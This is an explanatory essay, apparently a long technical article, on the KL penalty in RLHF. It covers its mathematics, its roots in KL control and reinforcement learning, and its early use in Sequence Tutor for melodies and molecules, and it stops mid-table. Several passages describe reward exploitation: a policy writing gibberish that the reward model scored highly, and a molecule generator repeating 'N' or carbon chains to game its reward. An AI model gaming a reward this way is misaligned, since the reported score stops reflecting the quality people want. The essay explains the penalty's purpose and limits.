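# The KL Penalty in Language-Model RLHF: Where It Came From and What It Was Meant to Do

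## What the penalty measures and how it enters the reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to write text that people prefer. People compare pieces of text, a second network learns to predict their choices, and the language model then trains to raise the scores that network gives it. Most versions of the method subtract a penalty from these scores. The penalty grows as the language model moves away from its starting point, the model as it was before this training. It is called the KL penalty because it measures that movement with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced into statistics in 1951.

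### A language model as a policy

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To generate text, a program picks one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it.

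In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A language model is a policy in which the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, the OpenAI paper that applied the penalty to GPT-2, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) wrote ρ for the model they started from and ρ(y|x) for the probability that it continues a prompt x with the text y. They trained a copy of this model, the policy π, and kept ρ frozen as the reference model. The two models are identical when training begins.

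### RLHF in outline

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, describe the procedure as three steps that a team can repeat.

The first step is to collect comparisons. For each Reddit post in their dataset, they sampled summaries from several sources and asked people which of two was better. Earlier experience supported asking for choices rather than ratings. Ziegler and colleagues had tried ratings from 1 to 10 and found that labelers' scores drifted during training because people adjusted to the changing samples.

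The second step uses these choices to train a reward model, r, which is a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single score for a prompt and a response. Training pushes the score of the preferred text above that of the rejected one, so that the difference between two scores gives the log odds of a person preferring the first. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a gap of 1 means about 73%, and a gap of 2 means about 88%. Only differences matter in this training, so the zero point is arbitrary. Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scale so that the human-written summaries averaged 0.

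In the third step the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm changes the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. OpenAI's experiments used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). No person reads the texts that drive these updates. Ziegler and colleagues trained the reward model on at most 60,000 human-labelled samples, while the policy produced 2 million texts during its own training. Nearly all of the feedback therefore comes from a learned approximation of human judgement, and the policy can come to write texts unlike any the labellers saw.

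### KL divergence, with a small example

For a given prompt, the divergence of the policy from the reference model is

KL(π, ρ) = Σ π(y|x) · log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

where the sum runs over all possible texts y. For each text, take the logarithm of how many times more likely it is under the policy than under the reference model. Then average those logarithms, weighting each text by how often the policy writes it. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat; a text that is e times (about 2.72 times) likelier under the policy has a log ratio of one nat. The average is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise.

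Suppose "It was a" can only be followed by "good" or "superb", and the reference model gives them probabilities of 90% and 10%. Training moves the policy to 50% for each. The log ratio is log(0.5/0.9) = −0.59 for "good" and log(0.5/0.1) = 1.61 for "superb". Weighting each log ratio by the policy's 50% probability and adding the results gives a KL divergence of 0.51 nats.

Now exchange the two models, so that the average runs over what the reference model writes: 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5) = 0.37 nats. The same pair of distributions gives a different number, which is why KL divergence is not a distance in the strict sense, even though practitioners often call it one. The gap between the two directions can be far larger than this:

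| Policy's probabilities ("good" / "superb") | KL(π, ρ), as in the penalty | KL(ρ, π), the other direction |
|---|---|---|
| 90% / 10% (same as reference) | 0 | 0 |
| 50% / 50% | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| 100% / 0% | 0.11 | infinite |
| 0% / 100% | 2.30 | infinite |

In the third row, the policy no longer writes "superb" at all, but the divergence is only 0.11 nats. A text that the policy never writes has zero weight in the average, so it contributes nothing, however common it was under the reference model. The 0.11 nats come from "good", which has become slightly more likely. In the fourth row, the policy always writes "superb", which the reference model wrote one time in ten, and the divergence is about twenty times as large. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* likewise describes the penalty as large when the policy puts substantial probability where the reference model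 puts little.

Dropping some of the reference model's texts adds a small penalty, because their probability has to go to other texts, which then have a positive log ratio. If a policy keeps only some of the reference model's texts, in their old proportions, the divergence equals minus the logarithm of the share it keeps. The divergence is 0.69 nats if the policy discards half of the texts and 6.9 nats if it keeps only one in a thousand. Ziegler and colleagues let their policies drift by 6 nats on one story-continuation task and 10 on another, which is enough in principle to abandon all but one in 400 of the original continuations on the first task and all but one in 22,000 on the second. A penalty in this direction therefore does little to prevent narrowing, though it strongly discourages text that the reference model is unlikely to produce.

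The divergence in the other direction is infinite if the reference model can produce any output that the policy cannot. Lambert shows that ordinary supervised training minimises the divergence in this direction, averaged over the dataset the model learns to imitate. Course notes on approximate inference from the University of Edinburgh compare the two directions by fitting a simple distribution to one with two peaks. Averaging over the two-peaked target can place the centre of the fit between the peaks, where hardly anything is plausible, whereas averaging over the fit encourages it to concentrate.

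There is also a practical reason for the penalty's direction. Summing over all texts is impossible in practice, since GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens and so allows roughly 10^113 continuations of just 24 tokens. But an average over the policy's own texts can be estimated from samples, which reinforcement learning already produces. The trainer runs each sampled text through both models and takes the difference of the log probabilities. This estimate is right on average but noisy. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) points out that it can be negative, although the true divergence never is.

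### The penalised reward

The penalty enters training as a change to the reward. In place of the reward model's score r, the policy trains on

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

Averaged over the policy's texts, the second term is β times the KL divergence. The penalty coefficient β is an exchange rate: it fixes how many points of reward one nat of divergence costs. Take the two-word example again and let the reward model give "superb" 1 point and "good" 0. Moving "superb" from 10% to 50% raises the average score by 0.4 and costs 0.51 nats. With β = 1 the move loses more than it gains. With β = 0.1 the cost is 0.05 points and the move is well worth making. (The best possible compromise has an exact formula, which control theorists had worked out before anyone applied it to language.)

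β converts nats into reward points, so its size means little without the reward model's scale. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward model's scores to have a variance of 1 on the reference model's texts, while Stiennon and colleagues report only shifting the average score. A β of 0.05 may therefore constrain the policy much more in one system than in another.

The term can also raise the reward for a single text. If the policy is less likely than the reference model to produce that text, the log ratio is negative, and subtracting it adds to the reward. In the example, each "good" from the 50/50 policy adds 0.59β. Averaged over the policy's texts, the term never raises the reward.

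### From whole texts to single tokens

Since the probability of a text is a product of token probabilities, the logarithm of the ratio for the whole text is the sum of the logarithms for its tokens:

log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)] = Σ log [π(token | text so far) / ρ(token | text so far)]

Say the prompt is "It was" and the policy writes "a superb film".

| Token | Policy | Reference model | Log ratio (nats) |
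|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| superb | 0.50 | 0.10 | 1.61 |
| film | 0.40 | 0.50 | −0.22 |
| whole text | 0.12 | 0.025 | 1.57 |

Adding the three log ratios gives the last row, as does multiplying the probabilities and taking log(0.12/0.025). With β = 0.1, the penalty lowers the text's reward by 0.16 points, nearly all of it because of one word.

Implementations use this to apply the penalty token by token, although the reward model scores only finished texts. The InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), describes a "per-token KL penalty", and *Safe RLHF* (2023) gives the resulting reward as a log-ratio term at every step plus a score that is zero until the end. The total is the same as before as long as later rewards count as much as earlier ones, as they did in the training setups of both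 Ziegler's and Stiennon's teams. However, the learning algorithm has to estimate which of fifty tokens earned a good score, while the penalty is already assigned to specific tokens. *From $r$ to $Q^*$* (2024) remarks on the oddity of treating the whole response as one action in the reward but each token as an action in the optimisation.

### Two parts: entropy and cross-entropy

The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, so the divergence splits in two:

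KL(π, ρ) = −H(π) + H(π, ρ)

H(π), the entropy of the policy, is the average of −log π over the policy's texts. It is high when the policy spreads its probability over many texts and zero when it always writes the same one. H(π, ρ), the cross-entropy, is the average of −log ρ over the same texts. It is high when the policy writes texts to which the reference model assigns low probability. For the 50/50 policy above, the entropy is 0.69 nats and the cross-entropy is 1.20, so the KL divergence is 1.20 − 0.69 = 0.51 nats, as before.

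Subtracting β times the divergence therefore rewards the policy both for being varied and for writing text that is likely under the reference model. Some papers write these two parts separately. *From $r$ to $Q^*$* puts β log ρ into the reward, calls only that term the KL penalty, and adds the entropy as a separate term, which leaves the sum unchanged.

Reinforcement learning researchers had long used the first part alone, as an "entropy bonus", to keep a policy from settling too early on one course of action. The bonus is largest when the policy gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability, but such a policy produces random text. An entropy bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty with this uniform policy as the reference model, because the cross-entropy with a uniform distribution is a constant. In the two-word example, 50/50 scores higher than the reference model's 90/10 under the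 entropy bonus and lower under the KL penalty.

The second part fails differently on its own. If the only incentive is to write text that is likely under the reference model, the best policy always writes the single most likely text, which here is "good". Both parts are needed to penalize every departure from the reference model, including from its degree of variety. When Ziegler and colleagues replaced the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, the policy produced gibberish that the reward scored as overwhelmingly positive.

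### The reasons given for it

Ziegler and colleagues gave the KL penalty three purposes. It acts as an entropy bonus, and it keeps the policy near the range where the reward model is valid. In their style tasks it also supplied part of the goal, because labelers judged only style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic. Stiennon and colleagues kept the first two purposes. In the InstructGPT paper, Ouyang and colleagues mentioned only one, to "mitigate overoptimization of the reward model". Overoptimization means raising the reward model's score further without improving the quality people judge.

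These are claims about what happens in training, and the arithmetic above casts some doubt on one of them, because narrowing a policy's output adds little to the penalty. Most RLHF systems still use the penalty, according to Lambert, but in a 2026 lecture, *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, he reports that many recipes for training reasoning models and agents have dropped it. Why did researchers add the penalty, and do the reasons they gave hold?

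## KL control before language models

The KL penalty comes from control theory, where it was used to make hard optimisation problems solvable. Control theory studies how to steer a partly random system, such as a robot arm, at the lowest expected cost. The usual model is the Markov decision process, in which a controller picks an action and the probabilities of the next state depend on that action and the current state. The controller must balance an action's immediate cost against the costs of the states it may lead to. The Bellman equation expresses this balance, but it contains a minimisation over actions that rarely has a closed-form solution. In *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*, Todorov (2007) changed the problem so that the minimisation can be solved in closed form.

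### Paying to depart from a default

Todorov began with the probability p(j|i) that an uncontrolled system moves from state i to state j. His controller chooses new transition probabilities directly instead of picking from a list of actions. Its cost is the ordinary cost of being in each state plus the KL divergence of the new probabilities from the uncontrolled ones. The controller cannot assign a positive probability to any transition for which p(j|i) is zero.

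He described the KL cost as a system of prices. Before each move, the controller sets a price for every possible next state, then pays the price of the state that occurs. The price is the logarithm of the ratio between the state's probability under the controller and its probability without control. It is positive for states the controller has made more likely and negative for states it has made less likely, and the controller collects money when the price is negative. The average payment is the KL divergence. The per-token penalty in RLHF has the same form.

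With the cost in this form, the best probability of moving from i to j can be found with calculus. It is proportional to p(j|i) · exp(−v(j)), where v(j) is the expected future cost from state j. Substituting this into the Bellman equation makes the equation linear in exp(−v), so it can be solved with standard linear algebra.

Todorov tested the method by computing shortest path lengths in a network. The default was a random walk, and every step spent away from the destination had a fixed cost. With that cost set at 50, the computed lengths, rounded down, matched the true ones exactly. With it set at 1, they were too large, though almost perfectly proportional to the lengths computed at 50. The KL cost made the calculation possible but inflated the path lengths, so Todorov raised the fixed cost until the KL cost hardly mattered.

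Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, applied the same idea to trajectories, which are complete sequences of states. Their controller chooses a probability distribution over trajectories to minimise the average cost of the states along the way plus the KL divergence from the uncontrolled distribution. This is the RLHF objective with β = 1 if a trajectory is a text, the uncontrolled system is the reference model and the cost is the reward with its sign reversed. For some physical systems with Gaussian noise and continuous time, the divergence becomes a cost proportional to the square of the control force, a common penalty on effort.

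### The optimum in closed form

Kappen and colleagues derived the best distribution with a Lagrange multiplier. Rearranging the objective leads to the same answer and also shows how much every other policy loses. For a single prompt, the objective is

E[r] − β KL(π, ρ) = Σ π(y) · [r(y) − β log (π(y) / ρ(y))]

Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

E[r] − β KL(π, ρ) = −β Σ π(y) · log [π(y) / (ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β))]

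The right-hand side now looks like a KL divergence, except that the terms ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β) do not add up to one. Call their sum Z and divide by it to get a proper distribution:

Z = Σ ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β)

π*(y) = ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Now replace ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β) with Z · π*(y). The factor Z is the same for every text and the probabilities π(y) add up to one, so log Z comes out of the sum:

E[r] − β KL(π, ρ) = β log Z − β KL(π, π*)

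β log Z does not depend on the policy, so the policy scores highest when KL(π, π*) is zero. The best policy is therefore π*, the tilted distribution, which scores β log Z. Any other policy scores lower by β times its divergence from π*.

The formula multiplies each reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. Texts with equal rewards keep their relative proportions. Adding a constant to every reward changes nothing, because Z absorbs it, so the arbitrary zero point of a reward model does no harm. Texts that the reference model cannot produce remain impossible. (The optimum also has a reading as a Bayesian posterior, with ρ as the prior.)

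### A worked example

Suppose there are three possible outputs, A, B and C. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, the formula multiplies the probabilities by 1, e and e², which gives 0.700, 0.544 and 0.739. Dividing by their sum, Z = 1.983, gives new probabilities of about 0.35, 0.27 and 0.37. C goes from the least likely output to the most likely, but A and B still have a combined probability of about 0.63.

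| β | A / B / C | Average reward | KL(π*, ρ) in nats | Penalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.67 / 0.21 / 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.002 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.35 / 0.27 / 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| 0.25 | 0.002 / 0.04 / 0.96 | 1.96 | 2.11 | 1.43 |

The policy barely changes at β = 10, but at β = 0.25 a one-point lead in reward multiplies the odds by e⁴ (about 55), and C gets 96% of the probability.

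The policy that always writes C has an average reward of 2 and a divergence of log 10, or 2.30 nats. With β = 1 its score is −0.30, which is worse than the 0.40 the original policy scores. With β = 0.25 its score is 1.42, only 0.01 below that of the optimal policy, which keeps a little variety.

The same arithmetic shows how much the penalty protects against a mistaken reward. If one text is a million times less likely than another under the reference model, the two become equally likely under the tilted distribution when the first text's reward is higher by β log 1,000,000, or 13.8β. With β = 0.1, a lead of 1.4 points is enough, whether or not the reward is accurate.

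Kappen and colleagues found that changing the coefficient can change which kind of behaviour is optimal. They simulated two hunters on a five-by-five grid with a stag in the middle and a hare in each corner. A hunter could catch a hare alone for a reward of 2, but catching the stag took both hunters and brought 10. The default was random movement, and a parameter λ had the same role as β. With λ = 10 each hunter went for a hare, and with λ = 0.1 they met at the stag.

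The tilt explains the switch, because with λ = 10 it favours the stag over two hares by a factor of only e^0.6, or 1.8. That is evidently too little to make up for how rarely random movement brings both hunters to the same square. With λ = 0.1, the factor is e^60. In larger games, the expected cost changed abruptly near λ = 1, which the team compared to a phase transition in physics. A modest change in the coefficient can therefore have a large effect on what the best policy does.

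### From the formula to a policy

If the optimum has an exact formula, why does anyone need reinforcement learning to find it? To write text one token at a time, a program would need the tilted probability of each next token:

π*(token | text so far) ∝ ρ(token | text so far) · E[exp(r/β)]

The average on the right is over all the reference model's possible continuations after that token. It corresponds to Todorov's exp(−v), which also puts the value of the future inside an exponential. A language model has far too many possible continuations to compute this average exactly. A few rare texts with very high rewards can also dominate it, so a small sample may miss most of its value.

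This difficulty arises even in small control problems. Kappen and colleagues also planned the moves needed to stack blocks. With only four blocks, six locations and eleven time steps, the exact method needed about 15 gigabytes of memory, so they used approximations. RLHF avoids the calculation by adjusting the policy in small steps to raise the penalised score. By the identity above, raising that score is the same as reducing KL(π, π*), although training may not bring it to zero.

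The formula also assumes that some policy can produce the tilted distribution. Rawlik, Toussaint and Vijayakumar (2012), in *On Stochastic Optimal Control and Reinforcement Learning by Approximate Inference*, objected that for many control problems no such policy exists. They had given a counterexample in a 2010 preprint, *Approximate Inference and Stochastic Optimal Control*, in which the controller can shift a system's average position but cannot reduce the random noise around it. If the tilted distribution is narrower than the noise, no choice of actions will produce it.

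This objection largely does not apply to text generation, because the token a language model picks is added to the text without noise. The policy can therefore give whole texts any probabilities that the network can represent and learn. In a conversation, however, the model does not choose the user's replies, so it may be unable to produce a tilted distribution over whole conversations.

### Measuring divergence from the previous policy

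The methods described so far measure divergence from a fixed default. Many reinforcement-learning algorithms instead measure it from the policy as it was before the latest update, to keep each update reliable. An algorithm collects samples with its current policy, uses them to estimate which actions are better than average, and changes the policy accordingly. The estimates describe situations that arise under the old policy, so a large change can make them useless.

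*Proximal Policy Optimization Smoothed Algorithm* (2020) credits relative entropy policy search, published by Peters, Mülling and Altun in 2010, with introducing KL limits on policy updates. Kappen and colleagues point to an earlier use of KL divergence in policy updates, by Bagnell and Schneider in 2003. The best-known version is TRPO, from *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015). At each update, TRPO searches for the best new policy whose average KL divergence from the old one stays below a fixed bound. Its theory requires a bound on the divergence in every state, but in experiments bounding the average worked about as well.

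*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) offered PPO as a simpler method with some of the same benefits. OpenAI's guide *Proximal Policy Optimization* describes two main variants. One subtracts a KL penalty from the objective and adjusts the penalty's coefficient automatically during training. The other has no KL term and clips the objective to remove the incentive to move far from the old policy.

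*Modern Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) gives the penalty in the KL variant as KL(π_old, π), averaged over the old policy's actions. TRPO uses the same direction, which is the reverse of the one in the RLHF penalty. This direction prevents a single update from reducing an action's probability to zero, but the probability can still shrink towards zero over many updates.

Limiting how far the policy moves in each update does not limit how far it moves in total. In the example with A, B and C, suppose β is 1 and the policy produced by each update becomes the reference for the next. Each update then multiplies the current probabilities by exp(r), so after n updates the policy is proportional to ρ exp(n·r). Keeping ρ as the fixed reference and setting β to 1/n would have given the same policy.

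| Updates | Probability of C | KL from the previous policy | KL from the original reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 71% | 0.27 | 1.21 |
| 3 | 90% | 0.10 | 1.83 |
| 4 | 96% | 0.03 | 2.11 |

No step exceeds 0.34 nats, and the steps get smaller, yet after ten updates C has 99.99% of the probability. Adding up the steps also understates the drift, since the four in the table total 0.75 nats but leave the policy 2.11 nats from where it started. With a fixed reference and β = 1, C would stay at 37% however long training continued.

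Rawlik and colleagues conjectured in a 2010 preprint that the sequence of policies reaches an optimal one, and in their 2012 paper they proved the general result for the kind of update used in this example. The expected cost, measured without any penalty, converges to its lowest possible value as long as the first policy gives every action some probability. Their bound on the average excess cost is proportional to the best policy's divergence from the starting policy, divided by the number of updates. The starting policy therefore affects how long convergence takes but not the final expected cost. TRPO and PPO use different formulas, so this proof does not apply to them directly, but their limits on each update are not defined relative to the starting policy either.

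If an experimenter removes the fixed-reference penalty from RLHF, PPO still restrains each update, but the policy can end up anywhere in small steps.

### Uniform and informative defaults

*Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (Fox, Pakman and Tishby, 2015) used a fixed default for a reason much closer to those later given for RLHF. The paper aimed to improve Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the future cost of each action and treats the lowest estimate as correct. When the estimates are noisy, the lowest one is probably too low. Fox and colleagues compared this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the prize's value.

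Their method, G-learning, adds the penalty log(π/ρ), which keeps the policy partly random while the estimates are poor. The algorithm steadily weakens the penalty as data accumulate. (Their β is the inverse of the coefficient used here, so it grows.) They tested G-learning on an eight-by-eight grid with walls, averaging over 100 runs. When the rewards were noisy, it produced more accurate estimates and a better policy than Q-learning and four other methods. They also tested a method that always updated its estimates as though the default policy would choose the later actions. It did better than Q-learning at first and worse later, which supports the idea that a default helps mainly while the estimates are unreliable.

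A learned reward model creates a similar problem, because a policy trained to maximize its scores will tend toward outputs whose scores are too high. In G-learning, relaxing the penalty makes sense because more experience corrects the estimates. That reason does not apply to a reward model whose training has finished, since it does not become more accurate while the policy trains against it.

Fox and colleagues used a uniform default in all their experiments. The penalty then amounts to an entropy bonus, and the optimum is proportional to exp(r/β) alone. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) accordingly places maximum entropy reinforcement learning and KL control in one framework with the same objective. With β = 1, a uniform default gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. C's probability rises from 0.37 to 0.67 because the objective no longer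 takes into account that C was rare.

A second experiment showed that a uniform default still influences behaviour. An agent had to cross a grid alongside a cliff and received a penalty of 1 for each step and 5 for a fall. Close to the edge, it had to rule out downward moves, a large departure from moving at random, while further away random moves did little harm. G-learning therefore preferred the longer routes away from the cliff early in training.

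An informative default can make a move less likely without ruling it out. Fox and colleagues gave the example of moving into a wall, which is usually but not always a mistake. They advised choosing a default that contains everything known in advance and nothing else, and warned that a wrong one can slow learning. They did not test an informative default in that paper. Todorov's shortest-path default was a random walk along the links of a network, and the default in Kappen and colleagues' block problem picked uniformly among blocks and directions. Both defaults specified which moves were possible but contained almost no information about which were good.

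If an agent's default behavior achieves nothing by itself, the agent has to depart from it to achieve anything, so the KL penalty mostly limits what the agent can do. If the default is a model that already writes well, staying close to it preserves an ability that the reward may not measure. In 2016, researchers used a trained generative network as the default for composing melodies.

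## The first generators trained with KL control: melodies, molecules and dialogue

The melody network had learned from existing songs to predict the next note. Its tunes wandered without a theme, and 63.3% of its notes fell in passages that repeated a single note too often. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Sequence Tutor*, used reinforcement learning to correct faults like these, with rules from music theory as the reward. (They had released a first version of the paper in 2016.)

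The rules could not cover everything that makes a melody pleasant, so training on them alone risked losing whatever else the network had learned from the songs. The team saw this as a general problem, since hand-written rewards are often incomplete and sometimes wrong, and data may contain biases or fail to teach constraints that matter. KL control let them use both the rewards and the data, with the network trained on the songs as the default behaviour.

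### Using a trained network only as a starting point

Earlier researchers had also combined trained networks with reinforcement learning, but mostly to give training a good start. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, wanted to train directly on BLEU and ROUGE, which score a translation or summary by the word sequences it shares with one written by a person. They could not get REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning algorithm, to converge from a random start in a reasonable time. At each step, an untrained network in effect chooses among all the roughly 10,000 words in the vocabulary, while a trained one in effect chooses among about 50.

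MIXER starts with a network trained on next-word prediction. It then applies REINFORCE to the last two or three words of each sentence and continues the prediction training on the rest. The part trained with REINFORCE grows by a few words at a time until it covers the whole sentence. After that, nothing in the training keeps the network close to its original behaviour.

MIXER raised the ROUGE score for summaries from 13.0 to 16.2 and the BLEU score for translations from 17.7 to 20.7. But the summariser, which was trained with ROUGE as its reward, scored only 5.8 on the closely related BLEU measure, against 8.2 for the network with prediction training alone. A later image-captioning paper, *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr* (2016), found MIXER very sensitive to the schedule for switching between the two kinds of training.

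*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation* (Li, Monroe and colleagues, 2016) came closer to a KL penalty. It trained a chatbot on three hand-written rewards. One favoured replies unlikely to draw a dull answer such as "I have no idea", and another discouraged the chatbot from repeating itself. The third was meant to discourage ungrammatical or incoherent replies, which could still score well on the other two. Part of it was the log probability of the reply under a separate supervised model, divided by the reply's length. This is a form of the cross-entropy part of a KL penalty, but the reward had no entropy part.

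Another approach was to continue the prediction training during reinforcement learning. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained a summariser on a weighted mixture of a ROUGE reward and the usual prediction loss, because they expected that a model could raise its ROUGE score without becoming more readable. On news articles, reinforcement learning alone reached the highest ROUGE-1 score, 41.2, against 39.9 for the mixture and 38.3 for prediction training, but human judges rated its summaries the least readable. *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022) lists the average readability scores as 4.18 for reinforcement learning alone, 6.76 for prediction training and 7.04 for the mixture.

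The prediction loss, which amounts to a KL divergence in the other direction, needs human-written examples throughout training, whereas a KL penalty needs only a frozen model to score whatever the policy writes.

### The Reward RNN and three ways to learn

Jaques and colleagues used the weights of a trained LSTM, a type of recurrent neural network (RNN), to initialise three networks. They used two for learning and kept the third frozen. They called the frozen network the Reward RNN because its log probabilities went into the reward, but it is the reference model ρ, not a reward model trained on human judgements.

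The simplest of their three variants used Q-learning with a changed reward. Q-learning estimates the value of each action as the reward it brings now plus the value of the best action available afterwards. For each note, the network received

r/c + log ρ(note | melody so far)

where r is the reward from the music rules. The constant c has the role of the penalty coefficient β, since dividing the reward by c has the same effect on the optimum as multiplying the penalty by c.

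This bonus discourages notes that the original network considered unlikely, but the team pointed out that it leads to a deterministic policy. The earlier example with outputs A, B and C shows why. Their reference probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. With c = 1, the values are:

| Output | r + log ρ | Best policy with the bonus alone | Best policy with the full KL penalty |
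|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.36 | 0% | 35% |
| B | −0.61 | 0% | 27% |
| C | −0.30 | 100% | 37% |

C scores only 0.05 higher than A, but always choosing C still gives the highest average score, because a mixture can't average more than its best output. The full KL penalty also contains an entropy term, −log π, which makes an output less valuable the more often the policy produces it. At the optimum, all three outputs are equally valuable.

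A generator that always writes the same melody is of little use, so after training the Q-learning model, the team sampled each note with probability proportional to the exponential of its value. In the example, this gives 35%, 27% and 37%, the same policy that the full penalty produces. Sampling therefore restores the missing entropy term for a single choice. The two policies still differ over longer sequences, because during training Q-learning computes future value as though the model would always choose the best next action.

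The second variant, Ψ-learning, removes that difference. It replaces the value of the best next action with the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of all the values:

Ψ(s, a) = r/c + log ρ(a|s) + γ log Σ exp Ψ(s′, a′)

Here s is the sequence so far, a is the next token, s′ is the sequence with that token added, and γ is the discount factor. The policy is proportional to exp(Ψ). In the example, the best value is −0.30 but the logarithm of the sum is 0.68, because having several good continuations makes the sum larger. Rawlik and colleagues' original version of this algorithm used the previous policy as the default, while the new version used a fixed policy.

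The third variant, G-learning, came from Fox and colleagues, who had recommended an informative default without testing one. Its network learns a value G that leaves out the current token's log ρ. To choose a token, the program multiplies the reference probability by exp(G):

π(a|s) ∝ ρ(a|s) · exp G(s, a)

Since Ψ is the sum of log ρ and G, the two algorithms have the same optimal policy. Any difference between their melodies must come from how well their networks learned, not from the objective.

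### Melodies

The team extracted melodies that play one note at a time from 30,000 songs in MIDI, a digital format for musical notes. The original network chose among 38 actions at each step and predicted the next event in held-out melodies with 92% accuracy.

They based the reward on rules from a composition textbook. A melody should stay in key, begin on the tonic (the key's home note), follow large leaps with a suitable resolution, and have a single highest and a single lowest note. It should also contain and repeat motifs, but avoid repeating one note excessively. The rules carried very different weights. The reward fell by 100 points for each excessively repeated note, but rose by only 3 points at the end of the melody for a unique highest or lowest note.

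They set c to 0.5 because they liked the sound of the resulting melodies best. At that setting, the 100-point penalty is worth 200 nats, far more than the original network's preference for repetition could offset. To measure the results, they generated 100,000 melodies from each model:

| Measure | Original network | Q-learning with bonus | Ψ-learning | G-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excessively repeated notes | 63.3% | 0.0% | 0.02% | 0.03% |
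| Notes outside the key | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 28.7% |
| Large leaps followed by a resolution | 77.2% | 91.1% | 90.0% | 52.2% |
| Notes in a motif | 5.9% | 75.7% | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Notes in a repeated motif | 0.007% | 0.11% | 0.09% | 0.01% |
| Melodies starting on the tonic | 0.9% | 28.8% | 28.7% | 0.0% |
| Melodies with a unique highest note | 64.7% | 56.4% | 59.4% | 37.1% |

Q-learning and Ψ-learning fixed most of the faults but did not improve the share of melodies with a unique highest note. Jaques and colleagues attributed this to the small reward for having one. Discounting probably also contributed. With γ at 0.5, a reward's weight halves with each note of delay, so a reward ten notes ahead has about a thousandth of its full weight. The exact formula for the tilted distribution counts every token's reward and penalty equally, so with discounting it describes these policies only approximately.

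G-learning did worse than the original network on several rules. More than a quarter of its notes were out of key, and it never began a melody on the tonic. It satisfied the rule against excessive repetition without becoming much less repetitive. The correlation between notes one beat apart was 0.55, when it should have been near zero. The team described its melodies as energetic and chaotic. They suggested that the repetition came from multiplying directly by the reference model's probabilities, which strongly favour repeated notes. That can only be part of the explanation, because those probabilities enter the optimum of Ψ-learning in the same way.

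To test whether the reference model preserved anything the network had learned, the team trained another copy from the same starting weights on the music rules alone. By the end, its notes had an average log probability of −3.65 under the Reward RNN, a probability of about 0.026, or one in 38. The team called this essentially a random policy with respect to the original distribution. The comparison is loose, since truly random notes would score even lower under a network that concentrates its probability on a few notes. All three variants trained with the reference model kept higher log probabilities over 3 million training steps. G-learning's were the highest, so staying close to the original network did not guarantee a good melody.

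This comparison is the experiment's best evidence for using a penalty rather than relying on a good starting point alone, because the reward-only network had the same start and lost most of what it had learned. However, the measure favours the three variants, since log ρ was part of their training objective.

The team then asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to compare pairs of melodies. In 192 ratings, listeners significantly preferred all three variants to the original network. They also preferred Q-learning and Ψ-learning to G-learning. Q-learning and Ψ-learning did not differ significantly, which is plausible because the sampling step brings them so close together. The comparison left out the reward-only network, so it shows that tuning with music rules made the melodies more pleasant but not how much the penalty contributed.

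### Molecules

The second experiment in *Sequence Tutor* used strings that describe molecules. In the SMILES notation, creatine is CN(CC(=O)O)C(=N)N, so a network can learn to write molecules one character at a time. The team trained such a network, but only about a third of its strings described valid molecules.

The reward favoured molecules that were valid, had a high logP (a measure of how a substance divides between water and the solvent octanol), were easy to synthesise, and scored well on QED, a general measure of resemblance to known drugs. It also penalised unrealistically large carbon rings.

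The model exploited this reward. It could produce "N" (ammonia) again and again, or long carbon chains ("CCCCC..."), which have an unrealistically high logP. The team had to penalize strings that were shorter, and runs of carbon that were longer, than any in the training data.

The method already included a reference model, but this apparently did not prevent these exploits. The KL penalty depends on how improbable a string is under the reference model, which assigned carbon a high probability, so each further "C" added little to the penalty. A one-letter string incurs the penalty only for that letter and for stopping there. The penalty is a weak defence against undesirable outputs that are not very improbable under the reference model.

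With the extra penalties in place, they trained a model with Ψ-learning and c = 2.85 (the published table labels it "Q"), then generated 100,000 strings from each network:

| Measure | Original network | After training | Better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid molecules | 30.3% | 35.8% | higher |
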